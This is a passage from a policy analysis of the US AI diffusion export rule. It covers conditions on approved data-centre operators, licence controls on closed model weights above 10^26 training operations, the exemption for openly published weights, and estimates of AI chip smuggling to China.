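To limit security risks from ownership, BIS required operators to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence connected with Tier 3, a test borrowed from the rules for US contractors that handle classified information. Reviewers would consider the company's finances, its managers' connections and any record of unauthorised technology transfers. An operator with weak finances could therefore fail partly because a Chinese investor might gain influence over it later.

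BIS also asked operators to follow US policy in their wider business, which limited whom their corporate groups could work with outside the data centres. Operators had to obey US rules on investment in sensitive Chinese technology as if they were American companies, even if no American owned or ran them. They had to report any joint venture with a Tier 3 company, and they could have no ties, including joint research, to organisations that met the EAR's definitions of military or military-intelligence end users.

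Under the human rights terms, the operator was responsible for ensuring that nobody, including its customers, used its chips or any other item subject to the EAR for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive genetic data collection. BIS did not explain how a cloud company should detect such uses among thousands of customers, or when surveillance became "arbitrary". A state-owned operator in a country that censored the internet would have struggled to make this promise credibly, especially if government ministries were among its main customers.

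### Conditions on AI development

Every company in the operator's corporate group needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model even partly outside Tier 1. They also needed permission to rent out chips anywhere for such training to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1. A US company with universal approval therefore could not have let an Indian developer train a controlled model in its Virginia data centre without permission. A US company without approval faced no such ban on its domestic chips, but BIS advised it to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and to treat the job as a warning sign.

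Operators could still fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the allowance was 10^26. An operator in Indonesia could therefore have used 10^26 operations to adapt an American model, but was forbidden to use that many to train a closed model of its own. BIS did not specify in the paragraph setting this limit whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together.

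BIS made fine-tuning harder for Tier 2 companies by restricting where operators could store weights. Operators could keep a controlled model's weights in any Tier 1 country, but in a Tier 2 country only at a secure site that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. An Indonesian company running its own data centre could not have held the weights, even if the site met every security standard that BIS imposed on an American competitor. To fine-tune the model, it would have needed a Tier 1 partner at the site or network access to a model that someone else stored.

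Building security alone does not easily explain this difference. BIS may have thought that a Tier 1 company could better resist pressure from a Tier 2 government to hand over the weights. But a foreign government can also pressure an American company through its local staff and buildings. The storage rule helped keep control of advanced models with companies from the United States and its closest partners, regardless of how much it protected against theft.

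The restrictions still allowed most commercial uses. Operators could run models for customers, sell access to them over a network, and rent out chips for those purposes. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these services only if it imposed equivalent limits on computing in the United States. Operators could also train smaller models, and Supplement No. 10 did not prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights.

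### Reports, inspections and loss of status

Operators had to send BIS two sets of half-yearly reports. The first, due in January and July, listed the chips they had received and the dates of receipt. National operators also had to list their current customers in it. The second, due in February and August, counted the chips at each facility across the whole corporate group and recorded any that had failed or been lost, moved or sold. BIS needed this count to check that operators were keeping to the placement limits.

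The instructions for the second report appear to contain a drafting error. They excluded countries outside Tier 1 from the count of chips installed at each facility, although those were the countries where the limits applied. Operators still had to report their total computing power in Tier 2, so BIS could have checked the 25 per cent limit. BIS would have had more trouble finding an operator that exceeded 7 per cent in one country, unless it used the shipment records that the same report required.

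Operators had to keep records for five years, let BIS inspect them and visit the sites, and tell BIS if they stopped meeting any condition. If an operator broke the terms, BIS could revoke its approval in one country or worldwide, refuse it licences and impose other penalties under US law. The rule did not grade these penalties by the seriousness of the breach or guarantee time to correct a mistake. A universal operator could therefore lose access to every Tier 2 country because of a failure in one.

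An operator could also lose its position without doing anything wrong. If either government ended an arrangement between the United States and a Tier 2 country, BIS could revoke national approvals that depended on the arrangement and stop universal operators from working in that country. A bank financing a data centre would have had to consider this political risk as well as the operator's record.

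Supplement No. 10 did not require an operator that lost its approval to return chips it had already installed. BIS could stop further deliveries, which would have mattered a great deal to an operator that planned to replace its chips every few years, but much less to one that had already installed all the chips it expected to need.

### A US cloud company and a Tier 2 newcomer

The largest US cloud companies already sold FedRAMP High services to federal agencies and employed specialists in export controls and government security. They knew the assessors and could spread the cost of compliance over many data centres. The conditions on Chinese equipment would have changed little for them in the United States, where federal policy already discouraged its use. Their main costs would have come from bringing foreign sites up to the same standard, vetting local staff and redistributing their computing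 power worldwide to meet the placement limits.

A telecommunications company in Malaysia building its first AI data centre would have had to set up much of this from scratch. BIS allowed newcomers to present a "credible plan" instead of a record of secure operation, so inexperience did not rule the company out. But the company would have had to hire an assessor recognised by a foreign government's programme, find out which of its suppliers and investors had Chinese connections, and perhaps replace working network equipment. It would also have had to show its customer list to a foreign government, which some customers might have resented.

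A smaller difference, in the rules on reporting ownership, added to the newcomer's work. Every operator had to report stakes held by Tier 3 investors. BIS exempted stakes below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only for operators whose shares traded mainly on a stock exchange in Tier 1. A cloud company listed in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have had to find and report a Chinese fund's $500,000 holding that a company listed in New York could ignore.

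However, the newcomer could have had a larger chip allowance in a single country. The US company with one million H100 equivalents could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, which would have been more than a national operator's limit in the first half of 2025 but less than the limit of 80,000 from the third quarter. A universal operator would have needed almost 4.6 million H100 equivalents worldwide to match the 2027 national limit of 320,000 in one country. A newcomer with enough money and a cooperative government could have built a very large data centre without first building a larger one elsewhere.

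BIS therefore gave Tier 2 companies a way to build a large business running AI models, while reserving control of the most advanced closed models mainly for Tier 1 companies. The training limits would have mattered little to a Tier 2 company that wanted to rent out chips for customers to run models on, but they removed the main reason to build a data centre for a company or government that wanted its own frontier model.

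### Whether BIS approved anyone

It is unclear whether BIS approved any operator by either route, though it did prepare for shipments to approved operators. A notice titled *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* announced new codes in the government's export filing system, C76 for universal operators and C77 for national ones. Exporters would have needed these codes as soon as an approval took effect, so the codes do not show that BIS approved anyone.

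Given the timing, BIS probably approved no operators before it abandoned enforcement in May 2025. A well-prepared Tier 1 company could have applied in February and received an answer in March, if BIS had met its 30-day target. But it would have had to wait until September to ship to any new data centre that its application had not covered. A Tier 2 company faced a review with no deadline and might also have needed an agreement between governments. Most companies had little reason to hurry, because they could ship to much of Tier 2 without a licence until May 15.

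The scheme stayed in the regulations after the May 2025 announcement, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still listed its conditions in late August 2026. But by then most companies had no reason to accept them, because BIS was not enforcing the country quotas and buyers in much of Tier 2 could again order chips without a licence. Approval could still have saved a company paperwork in places where the 2023 controls remained, such as the Gulf states.

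## The licence requirement for closed model weights

The chip limits would have made it harder to train a frontier model in most countries, but they did not stop a company from training one in the United States and sending a copy of its weights abroad. To control such exports, BIS added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence to export them to any country.

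The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concentrated on weights because a rival can often obtain everything else. Developers publish many model architectures, and engineers can work out others, but a model without trained weights produces nonsense. BIS added in the preamble that anyone holding the weights can more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon. A leak could also be permanent, because ordinary computers can copy and share the weights.

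### How BIS counted operations

The entry is one line, followed by several long notes. The line covers the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government.

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. The notes show how to count them with a very simple network, a single layer connecting I input neurons to O output neurons:

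- The layer has N = I × O parameters.
- To produce an output, it performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations.
- To work out how each parameter should change, training needs another 4N operations.
- Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations.

For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it over. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

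Unlike TPP, this count did not depend on bit length. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could finish the same training run in roughly half the time on the same chips, but the number of operations would not change.

The operation count included training after the first main stage, but not collecting and preparing data. For example, a developer might have used 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a closed model, and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have brought the model's weights under export control.

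BIS also anticipated that a developer might use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and then export the smaller one. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the weights of the generating model were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on text from the same company's closed model trained with 9 × 10^25, would therefore have counted as at least 1.1 × 10^26. If several closed models supplied data, only the largest training run counted, and no operation counted twice.

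This provision could have applied to some very modest products. A company that used its best closed model to train a cheap phone assistant might have had to guard the assistant's weights as closely as the original model's. The assistant would have been exempt only if openly published models had already overtaken it. The next section covers this exemption and published weights.

Developers who modified a published model could keep their version private without coming under ECCN 4E091, as long as their additional training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. A court would normally follow the regulation, but a developer planning a run of 2.2 × 10^25 operations would have wanted to ask BIS first.

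### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to exports to Britain and Japan as well as to Malaysia and China. It also covered later shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies within a foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave inconsistent accounts of how it would judge applications. One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to every application. Another applies a presumption of denial to destinations outside Tier 1 and of approval to those inside it. The regulation, as reproduced by AGORA, sets a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered outside Tier 1, and states no presumption for Tier 1 recipients. A Malaysian company with an office in Frankfurt could therefore have expected approval under the second passage but denial under the regulation.

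For a Tier 2 company, the policy on weights was much stricter than the policy on chips. BIS set no quota of weights within which it would presume approval, and government assurances did not change the presumption of denial. BIS argued that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

Tier 1 companies would rarely have needed to apply for a licence. The Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) licence exception, which also covered chips within Tier 1, allowed them to receive controlled weights anywhere outside Tier 3. The weights had to stay in a facility that met BIS's standards for approved data centre operators on site security, protection of AI systems and staff vetting, though the facility itself did not need approval. No other licence exception was available for weights.

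Read literally, the exception imposed these security standards even on weights going from California to London, because its general permission for shipments within Tier 1 listed chips and related technology but not weights. Weights appeared only in the paragraph that contained the storage conditions. The exception was more relaxed for weights than for chips in one respect, since BIS did not require the certificate it demanded from chip buyers. Exporters had to keep records, but BIS would not automatically have learned where American companies were storing copies of their best models.

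Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if the release takes place in the United States. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so without an exemption they might have needed licences for their own staff. BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries. A Chinese citizen on a US developer's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence, although an Iranian might still have needed one under separate anti-terrorism controls.

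The wording probably did not cover visiting academics or short-term contractors. It also did not cover the staff of Tier 2 companies, so an Indian company with a laboratory in California could have needed a licence to let its own Indian engineers there handle a controlled model.

### Models trained abroad and the warning to cloud providers

BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for weights so that developers could not avoid the licence requirement by training abroad. The rule treated a foreign data centre like a factory and the trained model as its product. If the data centre's chips or servers were advanced computing items subject to the EAR, any ECCN 4E091 weights produced there were also subject to the EAR, whatever their intended destination.

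US jurisdiction over models trained abroad depended on the control over the chips. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology was subject to US rules, and so was a model trained on it in Abu Dhabi, even if no American had worked on the model. The model remained subject to those rules even if it was later fine-tuned on uncontrolled computers. The rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, but BIS believed that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and had found that many foreign developers were using advanced chips made with American technology.

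The owner of a model subject to the EAR needed a licence only to send the weights to another country or transfer them to someone else. ECCN 4E091 therefore did not prohibit a foreign company from training a model of any size on its own chips and using it in its own country, though the chip quotas were meant to make that difficult.

Renting chips made the control harder to apply. If a cloud provider gives the finished weights to a foreign customer's American subsidiary, the weights have not left the country, but the subsidiary could then quickly send them to its parent company abroad. BIS added a warning about this to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists red flags, or signs that a transaction may lead to a violation.

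Red flag 28 applies when a provider is about to help train an ECCN 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or parent outside Tier 1. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence where it needs one, or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a required licence, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. In the preamble, BIS used foreign companies' US subsidiaries as an example to explain the warning, but the red flag's wording covers any customer with its headquarters or parent outside Tier 1.

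Since BIS would presumably deny most of these licences, a cautious provider might have refused the work. But the warning relied on the customer's honesty. A customer could say it planned to keep the model in the United States and change its mind a year later, and BIS did not tell providers how to check.

### Four cases

Suppose a US company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to run it in its own data centre in Malaysia to serve customers there. Copying the weights to Malaysia is an export, but the company could use the AIA exception instead of getting a licence if the site met the security standards. A local subsidiary could hold the weights, since the regulation allows recipients whose ultimate parent is in Tier 1. The company would still have to get its chips into Malaysia by one of the routes described earlier.

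If a Malaysian bank wanted a copy of the same model on its own servers, to keep its customers' data on its premises, the US company would need a licence, with a presumption of denial. This would apply even if the bank's servers were as secure as the US company's, or if the weights were already in Kuala Lumpur and only had to move within the city. The bank could use the model through the US company's service instead, but it would then have to send its data out.

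A Gulf company that rents American chips to train its own model above the threshold faces different rules depending on where the chips are. If they are in Virginia, the cloud provider has to consider red flag 28, and the company needs a licence to bring the weights home. It could instead leave the weights in Virginia and offer the model to customers in the Gulf over a network. If the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the foreign direct product rule covers the weights as soon as the company trains them. BIS would probably have treated the provider's handover of the weights as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence, because it described the same step that way when explaining the red flag. If the company had trained the model on its own chips, it could have kept the weights without a licence. A provider with validated end user status would also have needed BIS's permission before renting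 out chips for this purpose.

A person in Brazil did not need a licence to use a US company's chatbot, and the company did not need one to provide it. The same was true when a Brazilian business connected its software to the model through an application programming interface (API), the usual way of selling access to a closed model. Users receive the model's answers but not its weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule placed no new restrictions on this kind of access. Older restrictions, such as those on dealing with sanctioned organisations, still applied.

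If the Brazilian business had trained its own model on the answers, it would have had to add the US model's 2 × 10^26 operations to its own model's total, provided the answers were unpublished and accounted for more than 10 per cent of its training operations. A small model trained in São Paulo on a few hundred American chips could then have become an ECCN 4E091 item. The business might never have found out, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret.

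### Was 10^26 a good threshold?

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capabilities because exporters could apply that measure without a government expert reviewing every model. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power generally perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before they begin training, so they could have known months before release, and before spending any money, whether a model would need secure storage and export licences.

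Developers can run the decisive tests of a model's abilities only once the model exists, and the results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try to get the model to perform. Training operations are much easier to count, and large training runs require so many chips that they are hard to hide. At the training speed assumed in earlier sections, 10^26 operations would take a single H100 about 70 million hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

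The weak point is the phrase "for a given architecture". Developers keep changing their architectures, data and training methods, and the same number of operations produces a better model each year. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them, but set no date for reviewing the threshold.

In January 2025, BIS set the threshold just above the models then in use. It wrote that controlling models below 10^26 would be ineffective because developers had already stored their weights around the world and foreign companies offered similar models. It described models at 10^26 as the next generation and knew of no open-weight model that had reached that level. Very few closed models, if any, were probably above the threshold at the time, but developers' secrecy makes it impossible to be sure.

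There is no good public count for 2026 either. The closest comes from the research group Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the BIS threshold. That count dates from soon after the December 2024 release of Google's video model Veo 2. Where developers gave no details, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that could overestimate the compute used for an unusually efficient model.

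Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thought the Mythos and Fable models could be above 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well.

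If Nesov is right, ECCN 4E091 would still have covered Anthropic's strongest models in 2026, but not most of its others. The company could have sent the weights of those other models to a Tier 2 buyer without an ECCN 4E091 licence or any of the storage conditions. These models are far more capable than anything available when BIS wrote the rule. BIS expected the dangerous abilities to appear in models trained with 10^26 operations, but some may well have appeared in models trained with fewer.

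Falling costs also bring strong models within reach of smaller companies. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations, for about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger model that predicted text better than every open base model. Magic estimated that a model this good would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods.

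These comparisons measure how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at designing weapons or breaking into computers. Even so, such a large reduction in computation is a problem for a fixed threshold. If the same reduction were possible for a model that used to need 10^26 operations, training it would take only 2 × 10^24, and BIS would have no reason to review it.

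One response is to lower the threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

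A lower threshold makes more sense for a safety law than for an export control. A law that requires developers to test their models and report on them can be useful even if similar models exist elsewhere. An export control achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good model from someone else, which is why BIS did not control models trained with less than 10^26 operations. With a threshold of 10^25, BIS would have had to justify refusing a Malaysian bank a model when the bank could download a comparable one.

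McCandlish also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a count of operations, loss takes better training methods into account. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

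Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the number only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. That works well for a reporting requirement like the one in Biden's executive order, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a developer. Under ECCN 4E091, the same number largely decided the outcome for Tier 2 companies, because BIS was unlikely to study a model carefully when it expected to deny the application. The government can also name the models it is worried about, as it did in a June 2026 order to Anthropic (described in a later section), but a developer cannot plan for such an order when it sets its computing budget.

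## Why openly published weights were exempt

A developer could take any model out of ECCN 4E091 by publishing its weights. Suppose a US company had trained a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the fixed threshold. It would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a bank in Malaysia, and BIS expected to refuse such licences. But it could have posted the same weights on a public website without asking BIS, and the bank, a Chinese laboratory or anyone else could have downloaded them. The rule required developers to guard the weights they kept private, but did not restrict open release.

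### The exclusion for published information

The exemption was much older than the rule. Export controls cover technology and software as well as goods, so without an exemption a professor might need a licence to print a textbook that foreigners could read. Section 734.7 of the EAR therefore exempts information that someone has made available to the public without restricting how others pass it on. Placing it in a library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough. In a note to ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the exemption covers model weights.

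Some models that people loosely call open might not have met the condition about restrictions. Many developers release weights under a licence, and some licences forbid commercial use or limit who may receive a copy. BIS did not explain which of these terms would stop weights from counting as published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also ended Supplement No. 10, the list of conditions that approved data centre operators had to accept, by stating that nothing in it applies to or prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Because publication had to be intentional, an operator whose weights were stolen could not call the leak a publication.

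This clause protects publishing a model but not the training that comes first. A model trained with 10^26 operations falls under ECCN 4E091 until its weights are public, so an operator in Indonesia would probably have needed permission to train one there, even if it had promised to release it.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

The exclusion also avoids most free-speech disputes over export controls. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they publish, such as a licence requirement. The government faced this objection in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them.

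The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a printed book containing encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code on it. Karn sued, and a federal court sided with the government in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A few months later another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

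These cases leave the legal status of model weights uncertain. Programmers write and read source code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them the way they read a program. The government could argue that releasing weights is more like handing out a machine than publishing an essay. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and share what they learn, and that *Junger* protected code even though code also makes computers do things.

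The publication exclusion also has limits. Section 734.7 keeps published encryption software under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, such as having public source code. BIS could have written a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, but that would have risked a lawsuit it might lose.

### The reasons BIS gave

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption mainly by weighing benefits against risks. It judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computing power and partly because the developers of closed models had better training methods that they kept secret.

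BIS listed people who could not do their work without open weights. Small research groups use them to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies adapt them for purposes that the leading developers know little about, such as translation apps. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks for themselves. A closed model's weights can be used only by the developer, those who negotiate access and anyone who steals them.

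The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, had already studied open weights for a report called for by President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In the report, published in July 2024, NTIA noted that companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. It advised against restricting open weights at that time because the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified. It left open the possibility of future restrictions and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. BIS cited the report and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

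Companies have continued to argue for open models. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia and IBM signed an open letter saying that these models improve safety and cybersecurity and help countries be self-reliant. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since everyone who downloads a large one needs chips to run it.

BIS's argument depended on open models remaining less capable than the best closed ones. Safeguards are as easy to remove from weights downloaded legally as from stolen ones. If a company had released an open model as dangerous as those that worried BIS, the benefits to translators and small laboratories might not have outweighed the harm. BIS acknowledged this by limiting its judgement to "for now", but it named no capability or amount of training at which an open release would need a licence. BIS would have had to write a new rule to require one, and it could not have recalled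 copies that people had already downloaded.

### How an open release could free closed models

An open release also affected closed models, because BIS did not want to control weights that were no better than what anyone could download. The threshold for ECCN 4E091 can be written as:

T = max(10^26, C)

Here C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. BIS specified calculating C for the most efficient published training methods and measuring capability with "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of AI models).

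The formula follows from two parts of the entry. The heading covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the second note excludes any model trained with fewer than C. A closed model was therefore controlled only if its training reached the larger of the two numbers. C had no effect while it was below 10^26.

Suppose that a company publishes a strong model, and that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold triples, with these results for three closed models:

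| Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| 5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The developer of the middle model could now have sent its weights to the Malaysian bank without a licence under ECCN 4E091. It could even have sent them to an ordinary company in China, although older rules on sanctioned organisations and military users would still have applied.

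The release would also have let developers add more training to published models and keep the result private. Their limit would have been 25 per cent of C, which in this example is 7.5 × 10^25 operations, three times the usual minimum allowance.

BIS described the exclusion differently in the preamble, as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. That wording compares what models can do, while the note compares how much computation was used to train them. If an inefficient developer used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model worse than the open one, the preamble would exempt it but the note would not. The note would also exempt a model much better than the open one if an efficient developer had trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations.

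### Estimating C and the effect of better methods

An estimate of C has to start from the open model's results rather than the number of operations used to train it, because its developer may have been unusually wasteful or may have used efficient methods that it never published. One could plot benchmark scores against training operations for models trained by published methods with known numbers of operations, then find the point on the curve that matches the open model's score.

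Suppose that such models score 60 after 3 × 10^25 training operations and 70 after 10^26. If the trend continues, an open model that scores 75 corresponds to about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. But if its true score could be two points higher or lower, C could be anywhere from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26. The uncertainty grows as models approach full marks, because large differences in training produce only small differences in score. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since a model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at writing software.

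A company could classify its own model as exempt only by relying on published guidance from BIS or published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If there were none, it could ask BIS for a ruling. A company with a model near the threshold might therefore not have known whether it needed a licence, even if it knew its exact training total.

Better training methods create another complication. As they spread, matching a given open model takes fewer operations, so C would probably fall. The AI company Magic reported a fiftyfold saving. If Magic published its methods and they worked at larger scales, a C of 3 × 10^26 would fall to 6 × 10^24. The threshold would then drop back to 10^26, and an unchanged closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, previously exempt, would come under control again.

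The Bureau of Industry and Security ruled this out. It explained in a note that, to provide certainty, the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". In effect, C could rise when someone published a better model, but it could not fall when training required fewer operations.

This gave exporters certainty, but it had a drawback. Suppose that C stands at 3 × 10^26 and training methods then become three times as efficient. A closed developer could use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as one that used to take 7.5 × 10^26. That model would be exempt despite being well ahead of anything public. BIS had meant to exempt closed models that were no better than open ones, but the frozen number would gradually have exempted better ones as well.

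### Whether the rule encouraged open release

Barath Harithas of CSIS argued in February 2025 that the exemption could work against the rule's aims. US export controls applied to any advanced model trained on American-controlled chips, unless its developer published the weights. Harithas thought Tier 2 countries might therefore use open release as an "escape hatch". China, which produced the most open models, would then lead a group of countries that Washington had hoped to keep aligned with the United States.

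The exemption gave some developers an incentive to publish their weights. The Gulf company in the previous section, which trained a large model on rented chips in Virginia, would have needed a licence to bring the weights home to Abu Dhabi. If it had published them, it could have downloaded them there without one. A developer that had added so much private training to an open model that the result was controlled could also have escaped the controls by publishing it.

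The counting rules also favoured open models, though less obviously. A company that trained a small model on a larger one's answers did not have to count the larger model's training if that model was open. A business in São Paulo that wanted to avoid ECCN 4E091 would therefore have been safer using answers from an open Chinese model than from a closed one.

But publishing did not help a developer get chips, and for most Tier 2 developers chips were the tighter limit. It also meant giving rivals a model that might have cost more than $100 million to train. That is easier for a government-backed laboratory seeking prestige than for a company that has to earn the money back. One such laboratory, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had already been releasing its Falcon models openly since 2023.

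Harithas's argument is more convincing about customers than about developers. A Malaysian bank wanting to run a model on its own servers could not easily have obtained the weights of a leading closed American model, but it could have downloaded a Chinese one without permission. Each such download also helps China's chip industry a little, because, as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* points out, chipmakers can tune their products to a model whose weights are public. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before companies had to comply, so the later spread of Chinese open models is not evidence of the rule's effect.

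BIS replied that controlling capabilities that are already public protects nothing. Nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free, and a licence requirement would only reduce its developer's sales. This is a good defence of the moving threshold, but a weaker one of letting anyone publish a new model that is better than everything already public, because that model's capabilities are not public until it is released. BIS's only other justification for allowing this was its judgement that open models were behind closed ones and likely to do more good than harm.

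### Open and closed models in late 2026

The gap between open and closed models would have determined how much ECCN 4E091 controlled. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold a year and capability keeps pace, the best closed model would use about 1.8 times as much compute as the best open one at a lag of 5 months, and about 13 times as much at 22 months. The control would have covered only the few models nearest the frontier if the lag were short, and almost nothing if there were no lag.

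By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and, by a rough estimate, some months behind the best closed ones. The lag probably still varies by task, as it did in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, the largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training it by distillation, which means using another model's answers as training data. If he is right, some of the gap closed through ordinary network access to closed models, and the rule placed no new restrictions on such access.

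Even so, open models had probably not raised the threshold. Magic's figures imply that the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $25 million to train by DeepSeek's methods. At the $2 an hour for an H100 assumed in the previous section, that buys roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. If computing cost less, the true number could be a few times larger and still be below 10^26. Kimi K3 may have taken more, but the amount of training a model received can't be determined from its size alone.

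On these figures, T would still have been 10^26, so a closed model above that threshold would have needed a licence, even though anyone could download open models more capable than the best closed models of January 2025.

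## Smuggling, rented computing and the means of checking

The chip quotas could have limited a country's computing power only if BIS knew where chips went after the sale. By January 2025, smugglers were moving large numbers of chips to China through countries that the rule put in Tier 2. Chinese companies could also rent chips in those countries without breaking any export rule.

### Estimates of smuggling

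The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied possible smuggling routes when there was still little smuggling to measure. CNAS (2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year through smuggling if they tried. That estimate soon looked low. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said industry sources had told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

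CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. The range was 1 to 40 per cent.

The most detailed estimate so far, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and uses two methods. For the first, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. The second method uses resale within China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters have found dozens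 of dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by their likely sales, then added an allowance for buyers who had bypassed them.

| Method | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and more than 13 times a Tier 2 country's quota. By the same estimate, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, partly because buyers switched to newer, faster chips.

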